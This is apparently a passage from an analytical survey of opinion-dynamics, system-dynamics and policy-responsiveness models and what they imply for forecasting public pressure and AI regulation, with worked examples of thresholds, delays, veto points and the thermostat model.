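Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people whose opinions started at random points on a scale from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps and 0.25 left one. They then repeated the simulation 50 times at each of 40 tolerances and again found fewer camps as tolerance rose, with the final average always near the middle of the scale. *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012) gives a rule of thumb that the number of camps is about 1/(2ε), where ε is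 the tolerance. The rule predicts about three camps at a tolerance of 0.15, where Hegselmann and Krause's run had two, so it is a better guide to the direction of change than to the exact count.

Camps form because people at the extremes hear only from people with more moderate views, so they move inwards and bunch together. These groups then draw in people from nearer the centre. The middle empties, and once the gap between the two sides is wider than the tolerance, they never influence each other again.

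The average opinion does not move in these runs because everyone has the same tolerance, equal in both directions. When Hegselmann and Krause made people more open to views on their right, the final average moved right. *Models of Social Influence*, a 2017 review of the field by Flache, Mäs and colleagues, describes a larger shift, in which a few extremists with very narrow tolerances draw almost the whole population to one end of the scale because moderates listen to the extremists, who listen to hardly anyone.

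### Joining in when enough others have

The sociologist Mark Granovetter was interested in what people do, which can differ a great deal from what they think. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the share of a group who must join a riot, a strike or some other action before that person will. The rule is

r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, and F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when a step adds nobody.

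His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 then joins in. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins too, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks the window, but the riot ends there because nobody else will join a single rioter. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. A modeller who treats a quiet month as proof that the public is content makes the same mistake.

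The result also holds when the thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter also gave the crowd thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters gradually rises to about six. Just past that point, the number jumps to nearly 100.

Friendships can also change the outcome. Someone with a threshold of 50% will stay out while 48 of the 100 people in the crowd are rioting. But suppose this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them already rioting, and counts each friend twice. The rioters then count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

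Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, about half will produce at most one rioter, while others may produce a large riot. Two similar AI scandals could therefore have very different consequences even if the public had not changed between them.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that real crowds may be less fragile than this. When they added a little randomness to individual behaviour, small changes in the make-up of the group mattered less and the outcome became more predictable. In the crowd of 100, someone with a threshold of 2 might join after seeing one rioter and restart the chain. The drop from 100 to one therefore depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly, though a modeller still can't predict what the crowd will do from the average threshold.

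In AI politics, thresholds matter most for visible acts such as joining a protest or sponsoring a bill. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 needed organisers who would start before many others had joined. Voters cast secret ballots, so they had less reason to wait for others.

### Taking cues from political leaders

The political scientist John Zaller put politicians and the media at the centre of *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). His account is known as receive-accept-sample. The course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare set out its assumptions, which amount to three steps:

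1. **Receive.** The more attention people pay to an issue, the more likely they are to take in a message about it.
2. **Accept.** People resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
3. **Sample.** When a pollster calls, people average whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. In an invented example, inattentive voters have a 10% chance of receiving a message from the opposing party and a 90% chance of accepting it if they do, which gives a 9% chance of changing their minds. Very attentive voters have a 90% chance of receiving it and a 10% chance of accepting it, which also gives 9%. Voters in between have a 50% chance of receiving it and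 a 60% chance of accepting it, which gives 30%. They are the most likely to change their minds because they often hear the message without recognising that it comes from the opposing party.

Because of the sampling step, poll results can change even when nobody has changed their mind. A person may hold several reasons for regulating AI and several against. After a week of stories about job losses, the reasons in favour come to mind first, but the same person may give the opposite answer after a week of stories about China.

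Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, finds signs of party influence in a 2008 survey of registered American voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. Little logic connects the two issues, but the parties had taken opposite sides on both. Zaller concedes that one survey can't rule out that well-informed people reasoned their way to these combinations of views.

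In the same essay, Zaller concludes that the core of his model holds up but that the book overstated how far leaders shape opinion. He cites research by Gabriel Lenz showing that voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but then give those positions little weight when they vote. Politicians also respond to opinions that polls haven't detected yet. In 1963, John F. Kennedy believed that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, though polls at the time didn't show that the public cared so deeply. Party messages therefore partly reflect what leaders expect the public to want. British and American politicians may also have been anticipating public opinion when they acted over Grok before Ipsos had asked the public about it.

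On Zaller's account, the current agreement between Republican and Democratic voters that AI is moving too fast may depend on their leaders not having taken clearly opposite sides. If the leaders split, the most attentive voters would divide along party lines first, and opposite shifts in the two parties could cancel out in the national average.

### When the average is enough

A modeller can safely track only average opinion when an event affects everyone about equally and each extra point of concern has the same effect on politics. The average is also enough for a modest claim, such as a prediction that concern will rise after a disaster.

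The spread of opinion matters when people act only once their concern passes a certain level. The network matters when a few people have a large audience, as the broadcaster did, and party cues matter when leaders disagree in public. Pollsters already collect the full spread of answers and can break it down by party, so modellers have little reason to leave this information out. Data on who listens to whom are much harder to get. None of the four families covers the effect of policy on opinion, unlike the thermostat model, in which people want less regulation once they have more.

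### Tests against experiments and surveys

Flache and colleagues found many more theories than tests of them. Bounded-confidence models, for example, depend on the tolerance, but Flache and colleagues knew of no research measuring its size or how it varies across a population. Testing is difficult partly because survey answers such as "somewhat concerned" are much coarser than the numbers in the equations.

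Some experiments support bounded confidence, but another found only that people's opinions move closer together, whether or not they start out similar. Other models add repulsion, so that people who disagree strongly push each other further apart. Early experiments seemed to show repulsion, but recent ones designed to avoid their weaknesses did not find it consistently.

The choice between these assumptions can reverse a conclusion. Flache and colleagues give the example of websites that mostly show users opinions like their own. In some models, such websites increase polarisation because like-minded users keep reinforcing one another's views. In models with repulsion, they reduce polarisation because opponents rarely meet. A forecast of how personalised AI assistants will affect public opinion would fail the substitution test until somebody established which assumption is right.

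The simple models don't match national surveys well either. In the 2012 European Social Survey, French answers on a left–right scale had a large central peak, smaller clusters on both sides and further peaks at the extremes. Each feature seems to come from a different mechanism, and a bounded-confidence model with random noise can't reproduce the whole pattern.

A stricter test came in 2026. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, calibrated four models on earlier rounds of the European Social Survey and used each round to forecast the next. Two were the classic bounded confidence models. The third came from experimental data, and the fourth combined several psychological effects, including conformity and intolerance. Their rival was a forecast that nothing would change, and they scored each model as

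V = 1 − (the model's error) / (the no-change forecast's error)

The error measures how far the whole predicted distribution of opinion is from the real one, so a model can't do well just by getting the average right. A perfect model scores 1, one that is as accurate as the no-change forecast scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras chose six series in which opinion had moved a good deal, including British attitudes to immigration, Finnish satisfaction with democracy and Hungarians' trust in other people. This should have made the no-change forecast easier to beat, but no model beat it consistently, and the scores clustered around zero. During calibration, the software searching for the best settings reduced the tolerance or the number of meetings almost to nothing in most of the models, so the simulated people stopped influencing one another.

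The researchers also tested the method on artificial data generated by the models, to check that it could recognise a correct model. It generally could when opinions moved enough. The exception was the psychological model, which is so random that 72% of its runs did worse than the no-change forecast even on its own data and with the right settings. Its failure on the real surveys is therefore hard to interpret and less informative than the failure of the other three models.

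The test covered only four models and six series, and did not include Granovetter's thresholds or Zaller's account. Moor-Smith and Carpentras warn against extending the result to every model of this kind. The simulated people also respond only to one another, while real Britons forming views on immigration could also react to governments, newspapers and a referendum. A model that included news might do better. AI scenarios need such a model either way, because they usually begin with an incident.

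For now, modellers have no good reason to expect an off-the-shelf model of social influence to forecast public opinion about two years ahead better than the latest survey does. The average alone is not enough, because a no-change forecast based on that survey carries forward the whole spread of opinion. Starting from the full set of answers takes almost no extra work and keeps information that would matter if the outcome depended on a threshold or a party split.

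### Explaining without forecasting

Defenders of these models can reply that most were never meant to forecast. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, says the usual aim is to find a small set of principles that is enough to produce a pattern such as consensus or polarisation. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, faced with equations that kept ending in agreement, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community. Bounded confidence is one answer, and it shows that a society can split even if nobody dislikes anybody and every conversation brings people closer together.

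This defence is fair. Granovetter's crowd example doesn't need data, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that two groups with nearly the same average must behave alike. But showing that a mechanism could produce a pattern doesn't show that it did. Narrow tolerance, repulsion and party cues can each leave a country with two camps, so observing the camps isn't enough to identify the cause or to determine whether more contact between the two sides would help.

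Flache and colleagues recommend that modellers state in advance whether they are exploring a theory or trying to match data, because the two aims call for different tests. The defence that a model is only meant to explain no longer holds when someone uses it to estimate the probability that a law will pass or to choose between policies. The same applies to simulations that replace the equations with language models acting as citizens. In an AI governance scenario, the four families of models are most useful as rival assumptions. If a forecast of public pressure holds under averaging but fails when people have thresholds or follow their parties, the modeller learns which data to collect next.

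## Equation models of AI regulation, and how their forecasts change with their assumptions

Models of social influence cover opinion but not law. Scenario models written as equations usually cover the whole chain from incident to law, and include a feedback loop because regulation slows the development that causes the harm. Two models from 2026 cover all or part of this loop. Their numbers come from judgement rather than a record of past cases, so their forecasts are weak. They are more useful for finding out which assumptions a forecast depends on, and even a model with two equations can show how much a forecast can change when its assumptions do.

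### The AI Safety Camp model

In AI Safety Camp's eleventh programme, held online from January to April 2026, Will Petillo led a project to map how the world might reach an international treaty pausing AI development. The project brief promised strategic insights for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause, and for its allies, but did not assume that a treaty was the best policy. In June, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues described their model in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*.

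A system dynamics model consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which are the rates at which they change. Software calculates the value of every stock at each time step. The team's model has three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, contains the technology and the market that drives it. It feeds into Perception, which contains present harms and the risk of future ones. Perception feeds into Response, where public concern, activism and industry influence determine how much domestic and international regulation there is. Response feeds back into Reality, because regulation limits the growth of capabilities.

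In the fairly detailed account of political pressure, economic dependence on AI generates money for lobbying against a pause, companies can narrow "safety" to mean low-stakes problems, and voluntary commitments can make binding rules seem unnecessary. The White House accord of September 2026 might have that last effect, but it is too early to tell.

Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of its assumptions no longer hold. The common scale keeps the arithmetic simple but makes the numbers hard to check. For example, a concern level of 0.4 cannot be compared with survey results until someone decides which answers count as 0.4.

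The model also uses only continuous quantities, so it represents harmful events by an "incident rate", roughly the average harm to expect at a given time. The modellers acknowledge that the harms that anger the public are often headline events that happen at unpredictable intervals.

The team checked the model by judging whether its simulation results seemed plausible, and reconsidered the logic behind any that didn't. They left sensitivity analysis for later because they lacked time and suitable tools.

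That gap affects their findings. WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that the speed of response to incidents and the transparency of companies are among the most powerful levers in the model. They suggest that even a light transparency law could matter a great deal if it helped governments react sooner to the next incident. The diagram makes this plausible, since the path from incident to regulation has many steps, and each one delays and weakens the response. But the claim that one lever is more powerful than another is about sensitivity, and they can establish it only by varying the numbers.

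The team also point out that pressure can grow as well as weaken along the chain. The public may react to what an incident implies about the future, or politicians may go further than voters ask, as British politicians may have done over Grok.

### A model of trust and controversy

Another 2026 model covers a smaller part of the loop in more mathematical detail. It combines Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, in which people hold on to part of their starting opinion, with a rule by which AI controversies breed further controversies. For each person, it comes to three equations:

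T(t+1) = a × (average trust among the people this person listens to) + (1 − a) × (starting trust) − b × S(t)

H(t+1) = γH(t) + βS(t) + αT(t)

S(t+1) = μ + H(t+1)

T is the person's trust in AI-run institutions, S is the level of controversy they encounter, and H is the memory of past controversies. The constant μ is a background rate of controversy, γ is the share of memory that remains after each step, and β measures how strongly one controversy contributes to the next. Trust also adds to later controversy through the small constant α, perhaps because people use trusted systems more.

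The system is stable if any disturbance eventually dies away, which happens when every eigenvalue of the matrix of its coefficients is smaller than 1 in size. The eigenvalues are the factors by which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink at each step. When memory is the dominant influence, this condition is close to a much simpler one, β + γ < 1.

If trust has no effect on controversy (α = 0), controversy settles at μ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − β), which rises steeply near that boundary. With μ at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, it settles at 0.5 when β is 0.4, at 1 when β is 0.45 and at 5 when β is 0.49. If β is 0.5 or more, it never settles.

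The model implies that a highly trusted institution can be close to collapse, because stability depends on the coefficients and not on the level of trust. When memory dominates, the shape of the social network has little effect on stability. In simulations of ten people, trust became unstable at nearly the same values of β and γ in a random network as in one divided into two echo chambers. This was true even though the two groups' average trust differed by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2 in the divided network, compared with 0.01 in the random one. In other conditions, the network can determine whether the system is stable.

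In the same model, no single scandal, however severe, can make a stable system collapse. A sudden jump in controversy halfway through the simulations faded in every network. This happens because the equations are linear, meaning that doubling a disturbance always doubles its effect. The claim fails the substitution test because Granovetter's thresholds would give the opposite result: one extra rioter can bring in the whole crowd.

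Nobody has fitted this model's coefficients to data, which is necessary before using it for prediction, according to its documentation. The model could help a modeller think about how public trust recovers after a scandal, but it doesn't represent government, so a forecast of regulation would need another equation for what the state does.

### A limiter that has to catch up

The AI Safety Camp team also made a miniature model of the contest between growth and regulation. They report that a self-reinforcing process levels off only if the gap between capacity and its limiter produces new limits faster than it produces new capacity. One pair of equations that behaves in this way is

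dC/dt = aG

dL/dt = kG

where C is the capability of AI, L is the level that regulation can keep in check, and G = C − L is the gap between them. The left-hand sides are rates of change. The constant a measures how fast unregulated capability produces more capability, and k measures how strongly the political system responds to the gap.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = (a − k)G, so the gap grows or shrinks exponentially:

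G(t) = G(0) × e^((a − k)t)

If k is smaller than a, the gap and capability both grow forever. If k is larger, the gap closes and capability levels off aG(0)/(k − a) above its starting level. If they are equal, capability grows at a constant rate. The table shows how far capability rises when a is 0.5 per year and the gap starts at 1, in arbitrary units.

| Time | k = 0.4 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
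| 1 year | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 years | 8.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 years | 31.9 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| Eventually | No limit | No limit | 5 |

After a year, the three cases are too similar for any realistic measurement of AI capability to distinguish, so a modeller who calibrated k on the first year of data would have little idea whether regulation would succeed.

WillPetillo and colleagues correctly note that everything except the ratio of the two rates changes only the graph's scale, not its shape. But policymakers need to know the scale. With k at 0.51 instead of 0.6, capability still levels off, but after rising 50 units instead of 5. If AI becomes dangerous at 10 units, the plateau for k = 0.51 comes too late to help.

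In the two equations, regulation can only slow AI down, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that governance can also steer the direction and quality of development. A rule that moved research effort from autonomous weapons to medical diagnosis might leave C unchanged. The equations also keep the constant a fixed whatever governments do. Paz argues that regulated companies learn and reorganise, often moving a risk elsewhere instead of removing it. A company that moved its training runs abroad, for example, would change both a and k.

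Even so, the model is simple enough to show exactly how three common simplifications change its forecast: leaving out delay, leaving out veto points, and averaging incidents.

### Adding a delay

So far regulation has responded at once. Suppose instead that it responds to the gap as it was τ years ago, because officials need time to notice a problem, draft a rule and bring it into force. The gap then follows

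dG/dt = aG(t) − kG(t − τ)

Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, set out the condition under which an equation of this kind settles down, a result originally due to Hayes. When k is larger than a, the delay must be shorter than

arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

With a at 0.5 and k at 0.6, the limit on the delay is about 1.8 years. With a longer delay, the forecast swings ever more widely instead of rising smoothly to a plateau. Regulators are reacting to outdated information, so they do too little while the gap is growing and keep tightening rules after it has closed.

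A stronger response shortens the longest tolerable delay. Raising k to 1 cuts it to 1.2 years, and raising k to 2 cuts it to 0.7. The limit is longest when the response is only just strong enough to work, and even then it is 1/a, or two years here. If a, the rate at which capability drives its own growth, were twice as high, that limit would fall to one year.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same trade-off in a different model. In this model, people or programs gain by breaking a norm but risk punishment by an institution, and the risk depends on how many were breaking the norm some time earlier. The share of norm-breakers settles down when there is no delay, but swings back and forth when the delay is long enough. Doubling the sharpness of the institution's response halves the delay at which the swings begin, other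 things being equal.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. Agents who took immediate advantage of lax enforcement were perfectly stable without delay, but 96% of runs were unstable once the delay reached about eight steps. Delay never affected agents who followed a fixed policy. Agents who learned from past punishments were in between, with 66% of runs unstable at a delay of 20 steps. The effect of delay on stability therefore depends on how the regulated agents behave, so a modeller of AI companies would have to decide which kind they resemble. Itkin calls the simplified equation "a caricature, not a forecast", and cites earlier work on a class of models in which delay does not harm stability.

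The swings in Itkin's model stay within bounds. In the two-equation model they grow without limit, which points to a flaw in that model. When regulation overshoots, G becomes negative and AI capability falls, as if people had forgotten how to build the systems. If capability cannot fall and nobody repeals a rule, growth stops for good the first time regulation catches up. With a two-year delay, and no regulation until those two years have passed, catching up takes just under ten years and capability rises by about 15 units, compared with 5 when there is no delay. If the delay is longer than about 3.5 years, regulation never catches up.

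Delay therefore matters in both versions of the model, but the figure of 1.8 years results only when capability is allowed to shrink. Because it depends on that assumption, it is not a sound estimate of how long governments have to act.

Real delays also vary, since a regulator can use existing powers within weeks but a new statute may take years. Bernard and Crauste prove that a system with a mixture of delays is at least as stable as one with a single fixed delay equal to their average. If half the response came at once and the other half after three years, the average delay would be 1.5 years, and the plateau would persist in the original equations. A modeller who knows only the average delay can therefore use a fixed delay of that length as a cautious assumption.

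Delay can also affect the technology itself. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines a model in which AI speeds up AI research, so that under some conditions capability becomes infinite at a definite date. If each idea must wait a fixed time, however short, before it helps with further research, capability stays finite forever. Growth can still be extraordinarily fast, with the number of digits in the capability figure multiplying by a constant factor in each delay period. If that factor is 2 and the delay is six months, a level of 100 becomes roughly 10,000 after six months and 100 million after a year. The assumption about delay therefore determines whether there is a singularity, but it makes much less difference to a government planning for the next two years.

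### Adding veto points

An example using the version without delay assumes that the public and the experts generate enough pressure to give k a value of 1. It also assumes that this pressure has to pass through several stages, such as a committee, two chambers and the courts, each of which passes on 80% of the pressure it receives.

| Number of stages | Remaining k | Eventual rise in capability |
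|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 42 |
| 4 | 0.41 | No limit |

A fourth stage removes the plateau because k falls below a. With three stages, capability still levels off, but it rises 42 units instead of 1 and takes about 58 years to cover half that distance. A modeller who reports only whether growth levels off would count this as a success for regulation.

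The 80% pass rate matters as much as the number of stages. If each of three stages passed on 79%, k would be 0.49 and there would be no plateau. Nobody can measure a legislature's resistance to within one percentage point, so the model can't support a firm forecast near this boundary. It is more dependable further away. With one stage, capability would still level off if the pass rate fell from 80% to 55%, although 10 units higher instead of 1.7.

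Treating a veto point as a leak is a simplification. A committee usually passes a whole bill or stops it, so the 80% is an average over many bills. That average is reasonable when governments make many small rules. If regulation depends on a single statute, as it might with a licensing law for advanced AI, a country's k will be close to either 1 or 0.

### Treating incidents as separate events

The AI Safety Camp team's incident rate raises the same problem for public opinion. Suppose a serious AI incident happens once every five years on average. Each incident adds 1 to public concern, which then decays exponentially at a rate of 1 per year, so a little over a third remains after a year. The government acts if concern reaches 0.5.

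In a model with averaged incidents, the incidents add 0.2 to concern each year while existing concern fades, so concern climbs towards 0.2 and levels off. It never reaches 0.5, so the forecast is that the government will never act.

If incidents instead happen at random, at the same average rate, the first one raises concern from 0 to 1, well past the trigger. The chance of at least one incident in five years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, so action becomes more likely than not, even though the average incident rate and the speed at which people forget are unchanged.

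Averaging can also produce the opposite error. If the trigger is 0.15, averaged concern eventually rises above it and stays there. When incidents are modelled separately, concern is below 0.15 about two-thirds of the time, because long quiet periods follow short bursts of alarm. A policy that needs steady public support would then be in much more danger than the averaged model implies.

The forecast also depends on how long a government needs to act. After a single incident, concern stays above 0.5 for only about eight months. If a law needs a full year of concern above that level, a second incident has to follow before concern drops below 0.5. The chance of that is about 13% for any given incident. The forecast has therefore risen from "never" to 63% and fallen most of the way back, although the average number of incidents has stayed the same.

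Averaging incidents, like smoothing salience, biases a forecast when the model also has a trigger. It would not bias the two-equation model's forecast, because regulation in that model responds in proportion to the gap.

### Changing several assumptions together

Changing one assumption at a time can miss how assumptions interact. In the three-stage legislature, for example, k falls to 0.51. If each stage also takes six months, the total delay is 1.5 years, which is within the limit of nearly 2 years for a response that weak. If the stages took just as long but passed on all the pressure, k would be 1 and the limit would be 1.2 years, so the gap would swing ever wider. In these equations, then, veto points that weaken regulation also make it more stable. This no longer holds if capability can't fall, because the stronger response then stops growth sooner.

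*Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), a companion paper to Itkin's, models a regulator who acts late and also misjudges whom to punish. Delay caused instability and misjudgement caused bad enforcement, but neither had a detectable effect on the other, although each was expected to make the other worse. A regulator prone to false alarms scored about 0.09 on a measure of governance failure, compared with 0.04 for one with perfect information, and the difference was much the same at every delay. Testing the two assumptions separately would therefore have given the right answer in this model, but only testing them together could show that.

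In every version tried here, a shorter delay either helped or made no difference, which gives some support to the AI Safety Camp team's emphasis on the speed of response. The claim that stronger regulation is better has less support, because a stronger but late response can be less stable. The support for shorter delays is still limited, since all these versions share the same basic loop and could share the same mistake, as Harris's objection to agreement among models would suggest.

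### Which assumptions matter and which values are true

Calculations like these prove conditional statements. For example, if capability reinforces itself at a rate of 0.5 a year and regulation responds at 0.6 without delay, growth levels off. They also show which assumptions a forecast is sensitive to, and therefore what researchers should measure. Here the priorities are the delay, the share of pressure that each stage passes on, and whether governments respond gradually or only once concern passes a threshold.

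The calculations provide no evidence that a is really 0.5, or that regulation responds to this kind of gap at all. Varying k cannot reveal its true value either. Statistical studies of whether policy follows opinion can narrow the range of plausible values, though they measure responsiveness in other policy areas and on other scales. A model fitted to past opinion and policy can narrow it further, provided the model also predicts data that were not used to fit it.

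WillPetillo and colleagues say that a result needing very precise settings would be a sign of a modelling error, but it may also reflect a real feature of the subject. The two-equation model is fragile whenever k is close to a, because a small change in either can then turn a plateau into endless growth. If real politics has a boundary like that, an accurate model would be fragile too. The right response is to widen the forecast until better data arrive. Adjusting the model until the fragility disappears would hide the problem.

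### Do the numbers give false certainty?

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that it makes poorly understood ideas look settled by turning them into precise numbers. For example, a public grievance score of 0.37 looks like a measurement even if the modeller guessed the formula behind it.

The AI Safety Camp team reply that building the model made them less certain, because assumptions they had never examined became uncomfortable once they had to state them exactly enough to calculate with. In their words, "Honest specificity generates uncertainty rather than suppressing it." They also say that the insight comes from drawing the causal diagram rather than from the graph, and that the simulation mostly serves to check that the diagram is consistent. Anyone who disagrees with a result can look for the arrow or number responsible, which is much harder to do with an argument in prose.

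The choice between averaging incidents and treating them separately changed a forecast from "never" to 63%, yet it is easy to overlook until someone writes down the equation for concern. This is a good reason to build models. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* depend on similar choices but don't state them explicitly.

Struggling with the assumptions made the modellers less certain, but this is a weaker defence of showing the results to people who see only the finished graph. The modellers also revised the model when its results seemed implausible, so a plausible result partly reflects what they already believed and can't count as independent support for it. *Lenses of Control*, an essay they cite in their own defence, warns that simplification makes a model easier to compute but less accurate, and that the resulting errors can compound in a chaotic and interconnected world.

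The team hope to reduce this risk by letting activists and policymakers, the intended audience, move sliders to match their own beliefs and see whether the result changes. Sliders work well for values such as the strength of the political response, but they help less with the model's structure. A user can change the incident rate many times without discovering that the model averages the incidents. The team also invite users to question the loops and arrows, but this means opening up the model and editing it, which few policymakers are likely to do. Publishing two or three versions with different structures, such as one with averaged incidents and one with random ones, would show the uncertainty to people who never edit the model.

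## Statistical studies of whether policy follows opinion

Every equation-based model of AI regulation needs a number for how strongly governments respond to public opinion, and so far modellers have guessed it. Political scientists have spent decades estimating this response for taxes, defence, abortion and many other issues. Their results, most of them from the United States, rule out some common guesses but leave a wide range of possible values.

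### Responsiveness and congruence

Responsiveness is how strongly policy moves when opinion moves. Matsusaka (2024) writes it as the slope β in

Y = α + β × Y* + e

where Y is what a legislator does, Y* is what the constituents want, α is a constant and e covers everything else. If legislators ignore the public, β is 0. Other researchers use the same equation for whole policies. Congruence is the closeness of Y to Y* or, for a yes-or-no policy, whether the majority gets its way.

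A government can score well on responsiveness and badly on congruence, or the reverse. Suppose four states each pass a law if support exceeds 65%, and support is 55%, 60%, 70% and 75%. The law passes in the two states where support is highest, so policy follows opinion closely, but it matches the majority's view in only half the states. Now suppose a legislature never passes anything. Its responsiveness is zero, but if majorities oppose six proposals in ten, its congruence is 60%.

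Real American states resemble the first example. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated each state's support for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. Policy responded strongly to opinion on the specific issue, even after they controlled for other influences, but it matched the majority's view only about half the time. Matsusaka found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time on ten high-profile issues across the 50 states, compared with the 50% that random policymaking would produce.

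Individual legislators follow majority opinion somewhat more often. Matsusaka also examined 4,094 legislators' votes on 32 laws in nine states where citizens can force a referendum on a new law, and found that legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. These laws were probably more contentious than most, because someone had to collect signatures to challenge them.

A modeller who assumes that the majority always gets its way would be wrong about half the time on the issues Lax and Phillips studied. But states with more support for a policy were more likely to have it, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that opinion makes no difference.

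### Which comes first

A comparison at a single moment can't show whether opinion or policy moved first. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, followed both in the United States from 1935 to 1979. They started from 609 repeated survey questions, according to Stollwerk, and identified 357 cases in which opinion had shifted by at least six points. Policy often moved the same way, especially after large and lasting shifts on salient issues, and opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, summarise this research as finding that opinion and policy move in the same direction about two-thirds of the time.

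*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) studies opinion as a whole instead of issue by issue. Its measure, policy mood, combines many survey questions into one index of how liberal or conservative the public wants policy to be. Changes in mood are correlated with changes in policy in all three branches of the US federal government. The paper describes two ways mood can affect policy. Voters can elect different politicians, or sitting politicians can change their positions because they expect to lose votes at the next election.

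The second route can be much faster, and it seems to dominate in the states. MIT News reports that Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw found little evidence that state policy responds to opinion through changes in the party in power. Instead, sitting officials mostly adapt to opinion. A scenario can therefore show policy changing before an election.

Anticipation also makes cause and effect harder to tell apart, because policy can change before the polls do, as it may have over Grok. Researchers can just as easily see opinion influencing policy when it isn't. A disaster may alarm voters and officials separately, leaders may persuade their supporters and then enact what those supporters now want, or people may come to like a policy once they have it. In all these cases opinion and policy match, but a campaign that only raised public concern would not change policy. Page and Shapiro's attention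 to timing helps with the last case more than with the other two, and they warned against concluding that democratic responsiveness pervades American politics.

### The thermostat model

Policy also changes opinion, usually by satisfying it. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat only until the room is warm enough:

demand = preferred policy − current policy

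Suppose the public wants AI rules at a strictness of 60 out of 100, and current rules are at 40. Demand for stricter rules is the gap, 20. If the government raises the rules to 55, demand falls to 5, although nobody's preferred level has changed. If an incident then raises the preferred level to 75, demand returns to 20. A pollster who asks only whether people want more regulation would get the same answer as at the start.

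This feedback matters for any model in which public concern drives policy. If the public wants rules at 60 and the government closes a quarter of the gap each year, rules that start at 40 reach about 55 after five years. If the modeller leaves out the feedback and holds demand at 20, the rules reach 65, which is stricter than the public ever wanted. The two-equation model of AI capability and regulation already includes this feedback, with capability in place of preferred policy.

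*The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien 1995) tested whether Americans' support for more spending fell when spending rose, using budgets from 1977 to 1991. Annual surveys asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. Wlezien measured net support as the share answering "too little" minus the share answering "too much", and compared its yearly changes with the money Congress had appropriated. A 1% real increase in defence appropriations lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points, after he allowed for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. The defence estimate rests on only 15 yearly observations, but it hardly changed when he removed the two years with the largest increases.

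The response was 15 times weaker for social programmes, at 0.18 points for each 1%. People reacted to total social spending but generally not to spending on individual programmes such as education or health. Wlezien attributes this to the public hearing less about those budgets. Most people probably know even less about current AI rules, so a modeller should not assume feedback as strong as it was for defence.

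He also found that demand for one policy can depend on demand for another. When a greater Soviet threat raised how much defence spending people wanted, their support for social spending fell. A scenario with a Chinese threat may need a similar link, because voters who want stricter AI rules might want them less if they feared falling behind China.

Later work supports the thermostatic model but limits where it applies. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, note that American welfare spending has risen while demand for more has stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the public's preferred level of spending rose too. *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien's 2010 book, extended the model to Britain and Canada. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien report that news coverage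 gives a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the public as a whole, not only the best informed, responds to it.

However, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostat model applies only to issues that divide the parties. Opinion on non-partisan issues behaves differently, and on issues involving a cultural shift it moves in one direction over the long term. AI doesn't yet clearly divide American voters by party, so opinion on it may not follow the thermostat model, or may do so only once the parties take sides.

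### Do average citizens matter?

Gilens and Page challenged the idea that policy follows the average citizen. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens and his assistants estimated support at different income levels, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

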